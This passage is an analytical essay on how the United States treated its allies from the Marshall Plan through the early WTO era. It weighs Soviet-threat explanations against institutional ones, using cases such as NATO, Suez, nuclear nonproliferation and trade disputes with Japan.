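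The United States showed restraint in accepting European quotas that discriminated against its exports, since it could have made equal treatment a condition of aid. The quotas probably reduced American exports only slightly at first. Europeans spent nearly every dollar they had on American or other dollar goods anyway, so the quotas changed what they bought more than how much. The losses grew in the 1950s as Europe built up reserves. Most of the main European currencies did not become convertible for foreign holders until the end of 1958.

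The United States was generous partly by setting aside the rules of 1944. In April 1948 the International Monetary Fund decided that Marshall Plan countries should ask it for dollars only in exceptional cases, which left the Fund with little to do in Europe during the recovery. Washington was also reluctant to accept new limits on itself. In December 1950 Truman stopped seeking congressional approval for the charter of the International Trade Organization, which his own officials had proposed. Congress imposed quotas on dairy imports in 1951, and the other members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allowed the Netherlands to restrict American flour in response. In 1955 the United States obtained a waiver with no time limit for its farm import controls. The Soviet threat evidently made Congress more willing to spend money on allies than to accept binding trade rules.

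### A promise to fight

The United States made a serious defence commitment in April 1949, when it and eleven other countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty. Under Article 5, they agreed to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and each promised to take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". This wording preserved Congress's say over going to war. But NATO was much harder to leave than the Monetary Fund, because no member could leave for twenty years, and even then it had to give a year's notice.

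Ikenberry sees the guarantee as part of the institutional bargain, though he notes that the United States never gave up the right to use force on its own elsewhere. The Europeans had asked for the guarantee, and some of them wanted protection against Germany as well as the Soviet Union. France was being asked to accept the rebuilding of West Germany and wanted an American promise first.

The timing of what followed favours the threat explanation. The Senate approved the North Atlantic Treaty in July 1949 by 82 votes to 13. In August the House voted to halve the first year's military aid to Europe. On September 23 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and within days Congress approved most of the aid he had requested. During the treaty hearings a senator had asked whether the United States would have to send substantial numbers of troops to Europe, and Secretary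 of State Dean Acheson had answered with "a clear and absolute 'No.'" In 1951, because of the war in Korea, Truman sent four more divisions to Europe, which probably reassured Europeans more than Article 5 did.

The same need for allies made threats against them hard to carry out. In December 1953 John Foster Dulles, Acheson's successor, warned of an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the Europeans failed to create a joint army with West German troops in it. The French parliament rejected the joint army in August 1954, but American forces stayed in Europe. Withdrawing them would have given up the territory that the joint army was supposed to protect. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955.

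### Why a stable alliance favours trade

The political scientist Joanne Gowa offers a more exact version of the threat explanation for trade. Trade lets each country specialise in what it does best, which raises its income and frees resources for arms. The leading state therefore has a security interest in trading with allies rather than enemies. A large country can also use tariffs to push down the prices of its imports at its partners' expense, but it has reason to forgo that gain if it cares about an ally's strength.

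The argument depends on the ally staying an ally. Take an invented case in which open trade gives an ally 10 and costs the leader 4 in tariff gains. Suppose the leader values each unit of the ally's gain at 0.6 if the ally stays and at −0.6 if it changes sides. With *p* as the chance that it stays, open trade is worthwhile when

$$10 \times 0.6 \times (2p - 1) \geq 4$$

which requires *p* to be at least about 0.83. At 0.95 the left side is 5.4 and the leader opens its market. At 0.75 it is 3 and the leader keeps its tariffs. Gowa expects *p* to be higher under bipolarity, when an ally that leaves one camp has only the enemy to join. With several great powers around, an ally has more places to go, and the leader has more reason to fear that it is enriching a future opponent.

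Waltz's reasoning implies that an ally gains from having an alternative to the alliance, whereas Gowa argues that allies get open trade because they have none. Both mechanisms could have operated, one after the other. In 1947 and 1948 American officials worried about losing France or Italy to the Soviet side, so they had reason to send aid quickly. Once that danger had passed, they could help those economies grow without much fear of strengthening the Soviet side.

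Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested the argument in "Power Politics and International Trade" (1993), using trade between pairs of major powers over eighty years from 1905. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. Its simplest form, with a term for alliances, is

$$\ln T_{ij} = a + b_1 \ln Y_i + b_2 \ln Y_j - b_3 \ln D_{ij} + c A_{ij}$$

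where *T* is trade, *Y* is income, *D* is distance, and *A* is 1 for allies and 0 for other pairs. A positive *c* means that allies trade more than their size and distance would predict. Gowa and Mansfield found that alliances had a large and statistically significant effect on trade, and that the effect was stronger under bipolarity than under multipolarity.

*Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long 2003) describes earlier findings on alliances and trade as inconsistent, which leaves the general relationship less certain. Even if the 1993 estimates are right, the world became bipolar only once in those eighty years. Every bipolar year in the data is also a year after 1945, when most of the allied powers were democracies, belonged to the GATT and the Fund, and had recently received American aid. A regression can't easily separate the effects of bipolarity and these other conditions on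 trade, and an institutionalist could attribute much of the effect to GATT and Fund rules.

Trade volumes are also an imperfect measure of restraint. For most of the 1950s Washington let its allies keep out American goods, which reduced the trade volumes used in the model. This policy fits Gowa's reasoning about the value of a richer ally but not her prediction of open markets, at least for the early Cold War.

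### Rules written against a rival

In *Orders of Exclusion*, Kyle Lascurettes (2020) extends the threat explanation from aid and trade to international rules. He argues that leading states seek major new rules when they see a serious threat coming, and design them to weaken whoever poses it. In the peace of Utrecht in 1713, for example, Britain had the other powers outlaw territorial gains through dynastic marriage because Louis XIV of France was using marriage to expand. In *The Life and Times of America's Liberal International Order*, Lascurettes (2021) adds that a rival with an attractive ideology leads to the deepest changes, including rules about how members govern at home.

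Lascurettes sees two American designs in the 1940s, a global one centred on the United Nations and a Western one that included both Bretton Woods and NATO. He thinks Americans took up the Western design as an alternative, and gave it priority only after the global one had disappointed them. He calls the Soviet threat the most important cause of this change. Many other scholars treat the two designs as layers of one plan.

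Ikenberry disagrees in *Roundtable XII-12* (Shifrinson, Ashford and colleagues, 2021), again tracing the postwar plans to the depression rather than to the Soviet Union. He also thinks the two theories overlap, since any club of democracies has to keep some states out while it binds the others together. Lascurettes grants that every order does some of both, but says his theory expects the leader to focus on the outsider it fears, while Ikenberry's expects it to focus on relations among members.

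The chronology supports Ikenberry's argument on the economic rules, since Washington had invited the Soviet Union to join the International Monetary Fund. The shift to a Western bloc after 1946 fits Lascurettes's argument well. His claim that the Western order admitted only democracies is weaker, because Portugal, then a dictatorship, was a founding member of NATO, which needed bases in the Azores.

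Seva Gunitsky raises a more general problem in the same roundtable: Lascurettes's theory is difficult to refute. Lascurettes can count new rules as a response to a threat and explain their absence by saying that leaders perceived none, and perceptions are hard to measure. The theory also explains less about how a leader treats the states inside its order. Lascurettes does argue that a leader can exclude a rival only if enough other states agree to join the leader's order. This gives the leader a reason to offer good terms, but only to the states whose membership matters.

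### One rival, two kinds of alliance

The United States faced the same main rival in Europe and Asia, but it joined a multilateral alliance with a common command in Europe and mostly made separate pacts in Asia, an arrangement often called "hub and spokes". A threat explanation based only on who the rival was can't account for this difference.

| Treaty | Members | The American commitment |
|---|---|---|
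| Rio Treaty, September 1947 | The American republics | An attack on one is an attack on all |
| North Atlantic Treaty, April 1949 | Twelve states | An attack on one is an attack on all |
| Philippines, August 1951 | Two states | To act against the common danger through constitutional processes |
| ANZUS, September 1951 | Australia, New Zealand, United States | The same as for the Philippines |
| Japan, September 1951 | Two states | The right to station troops, with no explicit duty to defend Japan |
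| South Korea, October 1953 | Two states | The same as for the Philippines |
| Southeast Asia (SEATO), September 1954 | Eight states | The same, but for the United States only against communist aggression |
| Taiwan, December 1954 | Two states | The same as for the Philippines |

SEATO had eight members but was much weaker than NATO, with no unified command or forces of its own. American officials even tried to avoid the acronym because it invited comparison with NATO. Hemmer and Katzenstein (2002), in *Why is There No NATO in Asia?*, ask why the United States took different approaches to alliances in Europe and Asia, and report that many prospective SEATO members would have liked an alliance on the NATO model. Acharya (2005), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, attributes the absence of an Asian NATO to a norm against collective defence among Asian states. Such a norm may explain why India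 and Indonesia stayed away, but not why Washington refused the governments that wanted a stronger alliance.

Ikenberry argues that the United States accepted fewer limits on its power in East Asia than in Europe because it wanted less from Asia. In Europe it hoped to unite the continent, support centrist governments and build a barrier to communism. It could not do this by force, so it had to bargain and accept limits on its own power. In East Asia it was dominant and needed less cooperation, so it had less reason to give up freedom of action. Europe also had several states of roughly equal size that could form a group, while Japan stood largely alone.

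This seems right about the late 1940s. It looks weaker after the Korean War, in which more than 36,000 Americans died, since a country does not fight such a war over a region it cares little about. Ikenberry can reply that the United States wanted to keep territory there out of communist hands but needed little from the region's governments besides bases and soldiers. His explanation then resembles the threat explanation, because it implies that the United States restrains itself toward an ally in proportion to the value of that ally's willing help.

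Hemmer and Katzenstein doubt that material differences were large enough to explain why the United States formed a regional alliance in Europe but not in Asia. They argue that Europe had more to offer than Asia, but that the United States was so far ahead of both that the difference was probably marginal. I think most economic historians would say this understates the difference, since Western Europe had far more industry than anywhere in Asia except Japan. Hemmer and Katzenstein are more convincing when they question the view, held by many scholars, that fear of Japan among its neighbours ruled out a regional alliance. Germany's neighbours feared Germany too, but Washington pushed them to accept West Germany harder than it ever pushed Asian countries to accept Japan.

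Their own explanation combines great-power status, the kind of threat in each region, and identity. American officials saw Europeans as fairly equal members of a shared community and Asians as part of an alien and in some ways inferior one. Hatch (2022) gives a similar explanation, which combines cultural identity with political power.

Other treaties of the period suggest that identity alone does not explain the guarantees the United States gave. Australia and New Zealand were English-speaking democracies that had just fought beside the United States, yet they received the same promise as the Philippines, which was weaker than NATO's. Turkey, which few Americans regarded as part of their community, entered NATO in 1952 with the full guarantee. Latin American states had a multilateral treaty two years before Europe did. Racial attitudes probably affected how much American officials trusted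 Asian governments to share in decisions, but strategic position seems to have mattered more for the guarantee.

Victor Cha, a political scientist and former White House official, argues in *Powerplay* (2016) that Washington wanted control over its allies. Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan both hoped to reconquer lost territory and might have dragged the United States into a larger war. In his account, a separate pact with each made them dependent on Washington and kept them from combining with other allies. The evidence is good for these two cases. In June 1953 Rhee released more than 25,000 prisoners of war to try to wreck the Korean armistice. He got his defence treaty, but South Korean forces stayed under an American-led command. In notes attached to the Taiwan treaty, Chiang's government promised to use force only by joint agreement, except in emergency self-defence.

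Cha's argument fits Japan less closely, since Japan in the early 1950s was more likely to fight too little than too much. He says the American aim there was to shape the country's recovery. The United States also wanted control over West Germany and got it through a multilateral alliance, so wanting control does not always lead to bilateral pacts. Cha replies that a very strong state controls small allies best one at a time but needs partners to help it manage a large one.

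*‘We need allies and collective security’*, a study from the Australian National University, starts from the danger that a client that does not want war may still draw its patron into one if its weakness invites attack. The client can show its patron that it will fight for the status quo by promising to defend its neighbours. Britain, France and the Low Countries made such promises to one another in March 1948, before the United States joined them. Japan could promise little because its 1947 constitution renounced war.

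Cha's explanation is the strongest of these for Korea and Taiwan, and Ikenberry's is the strongest for the overall contrast. Both leave an important role for the Soviet threat, which made Asian allies worth defending but also made their military adventures dangerous. Washington therefore supported these allies and limited their freedom at the same time.

As the Soviet threat grew, the United States spread economic help among its allies more evenly than influence. Asian allies shared in its generosity but did not get the voice that NATO gave Europeans. In 1946, before the break with Moscow was complete, Congress had required the Philippines to give Americans equal rights to its natural resources in order to receive full compensation for war damage. After 1950 the United States gave large grants to South Korea and Taiwan, opened its market to Japan, and sponsored Japan's entry into the GATT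 in 1955. It also revised the Philippine terms that year but kept many of the American privileges.

A multilateral treaty did not guarantee restraint. The Rio Treaty gave its members a vote, and the 1948 charter of the Organization of American States forbade them to intervene in one another's affairs. In June 1954 the Central Intelligence Agency helped overthrow the elected government of Guatemala, which had signed both. American officials justified their hostility to that government by citing communist influence. Guatemala had no Soviet army nearby, and the United States needed almost nothing that depended on its willing cooperation.

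## 1956 to 1989: Coercion and consultation inside the alliances

In autumn 1956 the United States used Britain's shortage of dollars to make it abandon the Suez war. Britain was one of America's most useful allies, with its own atomic bombs, an army in West Germany and bases from Cyprus to Singapore. If the Soviet threat protected valuable allies from coercion, Britain should have been among the safest.

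### Suez

Egypt nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal on July 26, 1956. Britain and France planned with Israel to take the canal back by force and hid the plan from President Eisenhower, who had made clear that he opposed war. Israel invaded the Sinai on October 29, and British and French aircraft attacked Egypt two days later. On November 2 the UN General Assembly approved an American resolution calling for a cease-fire and withdrawal.

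The fighting set off a run on the pound. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains that Britain held the pound at $2.80 by selling dollars from its reserves, which the Bank of England tried to keep above $2 billion. If reserves fell below that level, markets would expect a devaluation. Britain could draw a modest sum from the IMF almost automatically, but it needed much more, which required American support. France was less exposed because it had arranged its own IMF credit a few weeks earlier.

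Britain accepted the cease-fire on November 6. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, thought this would be enough to get American help, but Washington wanted the troops out as well. The war had blocked the canal and cut a pipeline from Iraq, so Europe was running short of oil. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* shows that Eisenhower's advisers discussed an emergency plan to supply it on November 8. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey wanted to hold the plan back until Britain and France complied with the United Nations. Eisenhower also worried that Arab producers would cut off everyone's oil if the United States seemed to be rescuing the attackers, so the delay was only partly meant to pressure the allies.

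Macmillan invoked the Cold War in a telegram of November 22, reprinted in The National Archives' *Suez and the United States*, telling Humphrey that an economic disaster would be "a major victory for the communists". According to Boughton, Humphrey replied that help would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". On December 3, a day before Macmillan had to reveal how far the reserves had fallen, Britain announced that it would withdraw. Humphrey then abruptly proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the IMF at once and arrange another $739 million in standby credit.

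The Soviet threat was a large part of Washington's reason for coercing Britain over Suez. Secretary of State Dulles had told the National Security Council on November 1 that newly independent countries would turn to the Soviet Union if the United States did not take the lead. British cooperation was valuable, but the United States might have lost the cooperation of many other governments if it had backed a colonial war. An institutionalist could add that Washington was enforcing the UN Charter, even against its friends. It did so at Suez, but it had not respected those rules in Guatemala two years earlier.

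The same rivalry gave the United States a reason to repair the damage quickly. The Export-Import Bank, an American government lender, gave Britain a $500 million credit in December 1956, and in 1957 Congress let Britain postpone some payments on the 1945 loan. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite that October, Congress relaxed the McMahon Act, and in 1958 the United States began sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain again.

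### Threats over nuclear weapons

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. Eisenhower did not mind the idea of a West German bomb, on the principle of "one main enemy at a time", according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. Kennedy strongly opposed it, and in September 1962 he told the British defence minister that the United States might have to "haul out" of Europe if West Germany started a weapons programme. American intelligence found no sign of such a programme in June 1963.

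Kennedy's worries grew in January 1963, when President de Gaulle of France vetoed Britain's entry into the European Economic Community and, a week later, signed a treaty of friendship with the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. In February, Kennedy warned Adenauer in a letter that Americans who felt unwelcome in Europe might push for a return to isolationism, though he promised to do what he could to prevent it (Schuessler and Shifrinson 2019). The West Germans then added a preamble to the French treaty affirming their loyalty to NATO. In *The Shadow of Exit from NATO*, Schuessler and Shifrinson argue that the United States got its way by encouraging its allies' doubts about the American commitment, whereas Ikenberry expects a leader to reassure its allies.

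Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, uses the West German case to argue that protection alone may not stop an ally from seeking the bomb, because a frightened ally can never be sure the protection will last. The patron therefore has to threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promise to stay if it doesn't. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, reports Gerzhoy's finding that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

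A simple inequality shows what the threat has to do. The ally gives up its programme when

$$P \times (q_c - q_b) > B$$

where *P* is what protection is worth to it, *q<sub>c</sub>* is the chance that protection lasts if it complies, *q<sub>b</sub>* is the chance if it builds the bomb, and *B* is the value of the bomb. Take invented values of 100 for *P* and 40 for *B*. If the ally expects protection to last with a chance of 0.9 whatever it does, it builds the bomb. A threat that lowers *q<sub>b</sub>* to 0.3 raises the left side to 60, and the ally complies.

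In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) doubts that threats of abandonment work this well, because they confirm the fear that made the ally want a bomb. In the example, a threat might also lower *q<sub>c</sub>* to 0.6, which reduces the left side to 30, so the ally builds the bomb after all. He thinks economic and technological pressure works better, and that nothing reassures an ally as much as American troops on its territory. West Germany's behaviour lends his doubts some support. Miller notes that it became interested in nuclear weapons again after President Johnson dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force. It did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until November 1969.

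Kennedy's threat was powerful because West Germany could not defend itself alone against the Soviet army. But the rivalry with the Soviet Union also made American officials cautious. The National Security Archive finds that State Department officials hesitated to push hard for a treaty that might alienate the West German government. NATO probably made the pressure easier to accept. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters with Nau and Schweller, the political scientist Robert Jervis attributes Germany's non-nuclear status partly to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which met many West German needs for security and status.

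South Korea began a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the Nixon administration withdrew about 20,000 American troops. It arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from reactor fuel, but cancelled the purchase in 1976 after American officials warned that it would endanger the wider alliance as well as loans for nuclear power. Taiwan gave up its own plutonium separation work under American pressure in the 1970s. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor after a scientist exposed continuing weapons work, though Taiwan's defence treaty with the United States had ended by then.

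The Soviet Union matters less in these Asian cases. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a separate American aim, which Washington pursued against "friend and foe alike" to protect itself from attack and keep its freedom of action. If so, rivalry with Moscow neither caused nor prevented the coercion. Lanoszka suspects that nonproliferation was sometimes a by-product of other policies. Disarming South Korea helped keep the peninsula stable while the United States improved relations with China, and the Ford administration did not press Japan for nuclear promises as hard as it could have. Japan was more valuable than South Korea and was a democracy, so the gentler treatment fits the threat and identity explanations equally well.

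### Sanctions on European companies

In 1981 West European companies were signing contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December, President Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On June 18, 1982, he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American licences, even if they had already signed contracts.

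The Reagan administration wanted to deny Moscow the income from gas sales and feared that Western Europe would come to depend on Soviet supplies. European governments wanted the gas and, in the middle of a recession, the jobs. They also objected that Washington was barring European manufacturers from trade with Moscow after resuming American farmers' grain sales there in 1981. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and probably Reagan's closest ally, had her government order British companies to honour their contracts, and France gave its companies the same order. Washington penalized several of the companies, but in November 1982 it lifted the sanctions and announced an understanding on East–West trade. France promptly denied that it had joined the understanding.

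The United States had been more successful in the winter of 1962–63, when West Germany blocked sales of steel pipe to the Soviet Union after Washington obtained a NATO recommendation against them. The Soviet Union was the target both times, but by 1982 West Germany was richer and less afraid. The Soviet threat was the reason for the 1982 sanctions but also a reason to drop them, because NATO planned to put new American missiles in five European countries starting in 1983 and needed their governments' consent.

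### European influence on American decisions

Coercive episodes can give a misleading picture of an alliance, because successful consultation rarely causes a public crisis. In *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995), Thomas Risse (then publishing as Thomas Risse-Kappen) argued that Western Europeans had influenced American policy far more than their strength would predict. His main cases are the Korean War, the nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In all three, the United States was much stronger than its allies and had vital interests at stake, so a theory based on power would predict little allied influence. Risse traced how American officials made decisions and looked for points where allied views changed what they decided.

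He describes several ways this could happen. Allied leaders could cite opposition at home to strengthen their case, and their officials could work with sympathetic Americans in disputes within the U.S. government. His argument relies most on norms of consultation, the shared expectation that democratic allies talk before deciding and do not use superior power against one another. He thinks these norms explain more than bargaining power does.

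The Korean War is good evidence that consultation could change American plans. In November 1950 the United States asked several allies whether its pilots could chase enemy aircraft across the Chinese border, and dropped the idea when they objected. As British prime minister, Macmillan pressed Eisenhower and later Kennedy for a nuclear test ban, and in March 1960 he persuaded Eisenhower to offer a temporary halt to small underground tests as part of a treaty. These were real concessions by a much stronger state, but ordinary bargaining and shared strategic interests could account for some of them, since Britain had troops in Korea and a war with China would have drawn American forces away from Europe.

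The Cuban missile crisis is weaker evidence for the institutional explanation. Kennedy chose a naval blockade before he told the allies, and he secretly promised Moscow that he would remove American missiles from Turkey, without consulting the Turkish government. Risse-Kappen rightly stresses how much American officials worried about Berlin, Turkey and the unity of NATO, but any alliance leader that needed NATO against the Soviet Union would have had the same worries.

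Risse-Kappen sees Suez as a breakdown of the norms, in which Britain and France deceived the United States and American leaders felt betrayed. The State Department record partly supports his view. Eisenhower called the British and French plan a "cabal", and Herbert Hoover Jr., the acting secretary of state, complained that it had fooled Washington. But they cited Arab opinion and the United Nations as their reasons for withholding oil. Eisenhower had opposed the use of force from the start, and he would probably have pressured Britain and France even if they had been honest with him.

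Norms are very hard to separate from bargaining power here, because the democracies with the most influence were also among the allies Washington needed most. Syngman Rhee's defiance over the Korean armistice does suggest that undemocratic allies had to bargain differently. Jervis thinks American willingness to listen depended partly on how the Europeans had behaved toward one another and the United States, but that behavior is hard to separate from NATO's existence. Vietnam would have been a harder and useful case, because European doubts about that war had little visible effect on American policy.

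### Détente, renewed tension and Japan

Détente, a period of easier relations between the superpowers, lasted from about 1969 until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Tension then stayed high until about 1985. If the Soviet threat explains American restraint, Washington should have treated its allies worse in the 1970s than in the early 1980s.

| Kind of conduct | Détente, 1969–79 | Renewed tension, 1980–85 |
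|---|---|---|
| Economic terms | A 10 percent surcharge on imports in 1971; tariff cuts agreed in 1979 | Pressure on Japan to limit car exports in 1981 |
| Consultation on the use of force | A nuclear alert in October 1973 without consulting NATO | The invasion of Grenada in October 1983 despite British objections |
| Joint decisions | NATO agrees on new missiles in December 1979 after long consultations | The missiles start to arrive in 1983 with the host governments' consent |
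| Threats and penalties | Pressure on South Korea and Taiwan over nuclear weapons | Sanctions on European companies in 1982 |

The record is too mixed to show that American restraint rose and fell with the Soviet threat. The most damaging economic decision of the period came during détente, when Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold in 1971 without consulting the allies. But the United States was running short of gold and might have done the same in a tenser year. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration consulted Europeans carefully over missiles but imposed sanctions on their companies over the Soviet gas pipeline. This may be because it needed their consent to station the missiles but wrongly believed it could stop the pipeline without their cooperation.

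American conduct as tension eased after 1985 fits the threat explanation somewhat better. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan discussed abolishing ballistic missiles with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, without first consulting the allies whose defence relied on them. The 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles stirred West German fears of abandonment, according to a Cato Institute analysis. Still, NATO had adopted the treaty's aim in 1979, so Washington was hardly ignoring its allies by signing it.

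American trade disputes with Japan also became harsher late in the 1980s. In May 1981, with Congress considering quotas, Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. This was fairly mild coercion, because scarcity let Japanese carmakers charge more for each car, while a tariff would have sent that money to the US Treasury. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling computer chips below cost and to help foreign makers sell more in its own market. Reagan accused Japan of breaking the agreement, and in April 1987 he put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods without the GATT's approval.

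The threat explanation would predict this timing, but the American trade deficit with Japan had also grown from about $10 billion in 1980 to $56 billion in 1987, which could by itself explain the tougher policy. In one dispute, the Soviet rivalry made things worse for Japan. After a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers, Congress imposed sanctions on both the subsidiary and Toshiba in 1988.

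Reagan did not make American protection conditional on trade concessions, although Japan depended on that protection and several members of Congress thought it was getting a free ride. Keeping trade and defence mostly apart was probably his administration's most important act of restraint toward Japan. But trade pressure kept growing. In May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall opened, the United States named Japan as a priority target under a new trade law and demanded better access to its markets for supercomputers, satellites and wood products.

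## 1989 to 2000: The first decade without a rival

The Soviet Union lost control of Eastern Europe in the autumn of 1989 and ceased to exist at the end of 1991. If the Soviet threat explains American restraint toward allies, that restraint should then have weakened. Several realists published forecasts early in the decade, so readers can check their theory against later events.

### The forecasts

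In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) credited the long peace in Europe to the Cold War, because two states dominated the continent instead of five, they were roughly equal in military strength, and both had large nuclear arsenals. His argument about NATO was brief: "It is the Soviet threat that provides the glue that holds NATO together." Without that threat, he argued, the United States would probably leave the continent, and the alliance might then disintegrate. He also doubted that Germans would long tolerate an alliance whose remaining purpose was to watch them.

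The forecast was conditional. Mearsheimer thought it quite likely that the Soviet Union would leave some forces in Eastern Europe and that NATO would continue at a smaller size. He knew that the Bush administration wanted to keep the alliance, and he urged Washington not to withdraw completely.

Waltz argued in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) that the United States no longer had a rival able to hold it in check, but that other countries would in time balance its power. His candidates were Germany or a West European state, Japan and China. He expected NATO, as he later put it, "to dwindle at the Cold War's end and ultimately to disappear". In *The Unipolar Illusion*, Layne (1993) was bolder about timing and expected there to be several great powers again between 2000 and 2010. He reasoned that some states grow faster than the leader and catch up, and that they have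 reason to fear a dominant state even when it means well.

None of the three was mainly writing about how Washington would treat the allies it kept, though Waltz came closest. He ended his 1993 article by hoping for American "forbearance" that would let other countries deal with their own problems, but added that he "would not bet on it."

By 2000 NATO had three new members and no coalition had formed against the United States. Layne conceded in 2006 that his and Waltz's predictions "were wrong", though he still thought the reasoning sound and saw China's rise as a possible late confirmation. He gave three causes for the error: other major powers had reasons to side with the United States as well as to balance against it; Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had trouble at home; and a state that already dominates is harder to balance against than one that is still rising. If he is right,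 allies had little to threaten Washington with in the 1990s, so they should have been easier to coerce.

### Why NATO survived

In the winter of 1998–99, Ikenberry argued that the survival of America's alliances was evidence against neorealism, and he credited that survival to binding institutions and American restraint. Because restraint is one of the causes in this argument, citing NATO's survival as proof of restraint would be circular. Ikenberry needs separate evidence of how the United States behaved.

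Waltz replied in 2000 that NATO had survived "mainly because the United States wants it to". He accepted that organizations develop interests of their own. NATO's headquarters had 2,640 officials in 1993, most of whom presumably wanted to keep their jobs. But governments had made the treaty and would decide its fate. He noted that the Triple Alliance and the Triple Entente, the opposing blocs before the First World War, had lasted for years with hardly any institutions because their members saw a pressing danger. He also thought that NATO had stopped working as a military alliance in the old sense. In July 1990 it announced that it would draw up new force plans, and within weeks its main European members cut their forces without waiting for the plans.

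Waltz saw NATO after the Cold War as a way for Washington to keep its grip on European foreign and military policy. He quoted John Kornblum, a senior State Department official, who called the alliance "a vehicle for the application of American power and vision" in Europe.

The reply is persuasive about who decided, but it seriously weakens Waltz's theory. He explains the failed prediction by saying that realists had underestimated "America's folly", and that a state with no equal can ignore the pressures his theory describes, at least for a while. With that exception, the theory explains little about the behaviour of the state that matters most here. The answer "because the United States wants it to" also does not explain why the United States wanted it. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers believed that American troops kept old European rivalries from reviving, and European governments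 mostly agreed. Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, said in 1990 that European security without the United States "simply does not make sense". An institutionalist would add that the bases, commands and habits of consultation already existed, which made staying much easier than starting again.

Both men were arguing about whether the alliance lasted, not whether the United States stayed restrained inside it. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) treat it as an open question whether one state's dominance leads it to rely more on force and less on consent.

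### Troops, bills and the Pentagon's plan

The United States kept troops where its allies wanted them, though it cut its forces in Europe from more than 300,000 to about 100,000. In 1995 the Pentagon promised to keep about 100,000 in East Asia as well. That September, American servicemen raped a schoolgirl on Okinawa, which set off huge protests there. The United States then agreed to hand back an air base on the island, but only once Japan had provided a replacement.

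The United States was less restrained with its allies about money. Other governments covered about $54 billion of the $61 billion that the 1991 Gulf War cost the United States. Japan sent no troops and depended on Gulf oil, so asking it to pay was reasonable, but Congress added a threat. In September 1990 the House voted 370 to 53 to start withdrawing American troops from Japan, 5,000 a year, unless Tokyo paid the full cost of keeping them there. Two days later Japan pledged another $3 billion for the Gulf. Reagan had mostly avoided tying such demands to American protection, even at the height of the 1980s trade disputes.

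In early 1992 newspapers obtained a draft of the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified Pentagon paper on strategy after the Cold War. The draft called above all for preventing any country, friend or enemy, from becoming a new rival on the scale of the Soviet Union. The United States should discourage potential competitors "from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role", and should respect the interests of the advanced industrial nations enough that they would not want to challenge its leadership. It should act with others when possible, but alone if necessary.

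The leak embarrassed the administration, and Bush's staff advised him to tell Chancellor Helmut Kohl that he wanted a stronger and more united Europe. Pentagon officials softened the language and published a version in January 1993 without the passage on new rivals. Layne thought the first draft accurately reflected official thinking. He noted that a 1991 Pentagon study had defined a manageable world as one in which nothing threatened America's role as a superpower. He later wrote that the Clinton administration toned down the rhetoric but accepted the strategy.

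The draft is weak evidence of how Washington treated its allies, because it was only a plan, and one that recommended treating them well. It is better evidence of motive. Its drafters wanted to reassure Germany and Japan so that neither would feel a need to become a great power. That motive doesn't quite fit either explanation. The threat explanation requires an actual rival, or at least one that leaders see coming. In Ikenberry's account, a victor binds itself because it expects to decline, but these officials hoped to put off decline indefinitely.

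Washington had already acted on similar reasoning in Europe. In 1991 France and Germany wanted to give the European Union a defence role through the Western European Union, a small defence group dating from 1954. Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, wrote to warn European governments against taking independent positions on defence. Waltz says the administration "quickly squelched these ideas". The Europeans eventually described the group as both the Union's defence component and NATO's European pillar, and Bush said he was pleased. Washington did put pressure on the Europeans, but it was partly taking sides in a European argument, because Britain and the Netherlands did not want a rival to NATO either.

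### Binding rules for trade

The best evidence for the institutional explanation comes from trade law. Under the GATT, adopting a ruling required every member's consent, so a government that lost a dispute could block it. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in January 1995, a panel's ruling stood unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The loser could appeal on points of law. If it lost again and still did not comply, the winner could ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods in proportion to the harm.

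Europe, Japan and Canada wanted protection from Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States punish trade practices it judges unfair. Washington wanted rules on patents and services, and quicker judgments, because European governments had blocked rulings in its favour. It got most of this, and in return it gave up its own power to block rulings and promised to take disputes under the new rules to the WTO before retaliating. In late 1994 the House approved the agreement by 288 to 146 and the Senate by 76 to 24.

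The WTO's first ruling went against the United States. Venezuela and Brazil complained that American clean-air rules were stricter for foreign gasoline than for domestic. They won in 1996, and the United States changed the rules the following year, although neither country could have forced it to. The stakes were small, so the case leaves open how Washington would have reacted to losing a bigger one.

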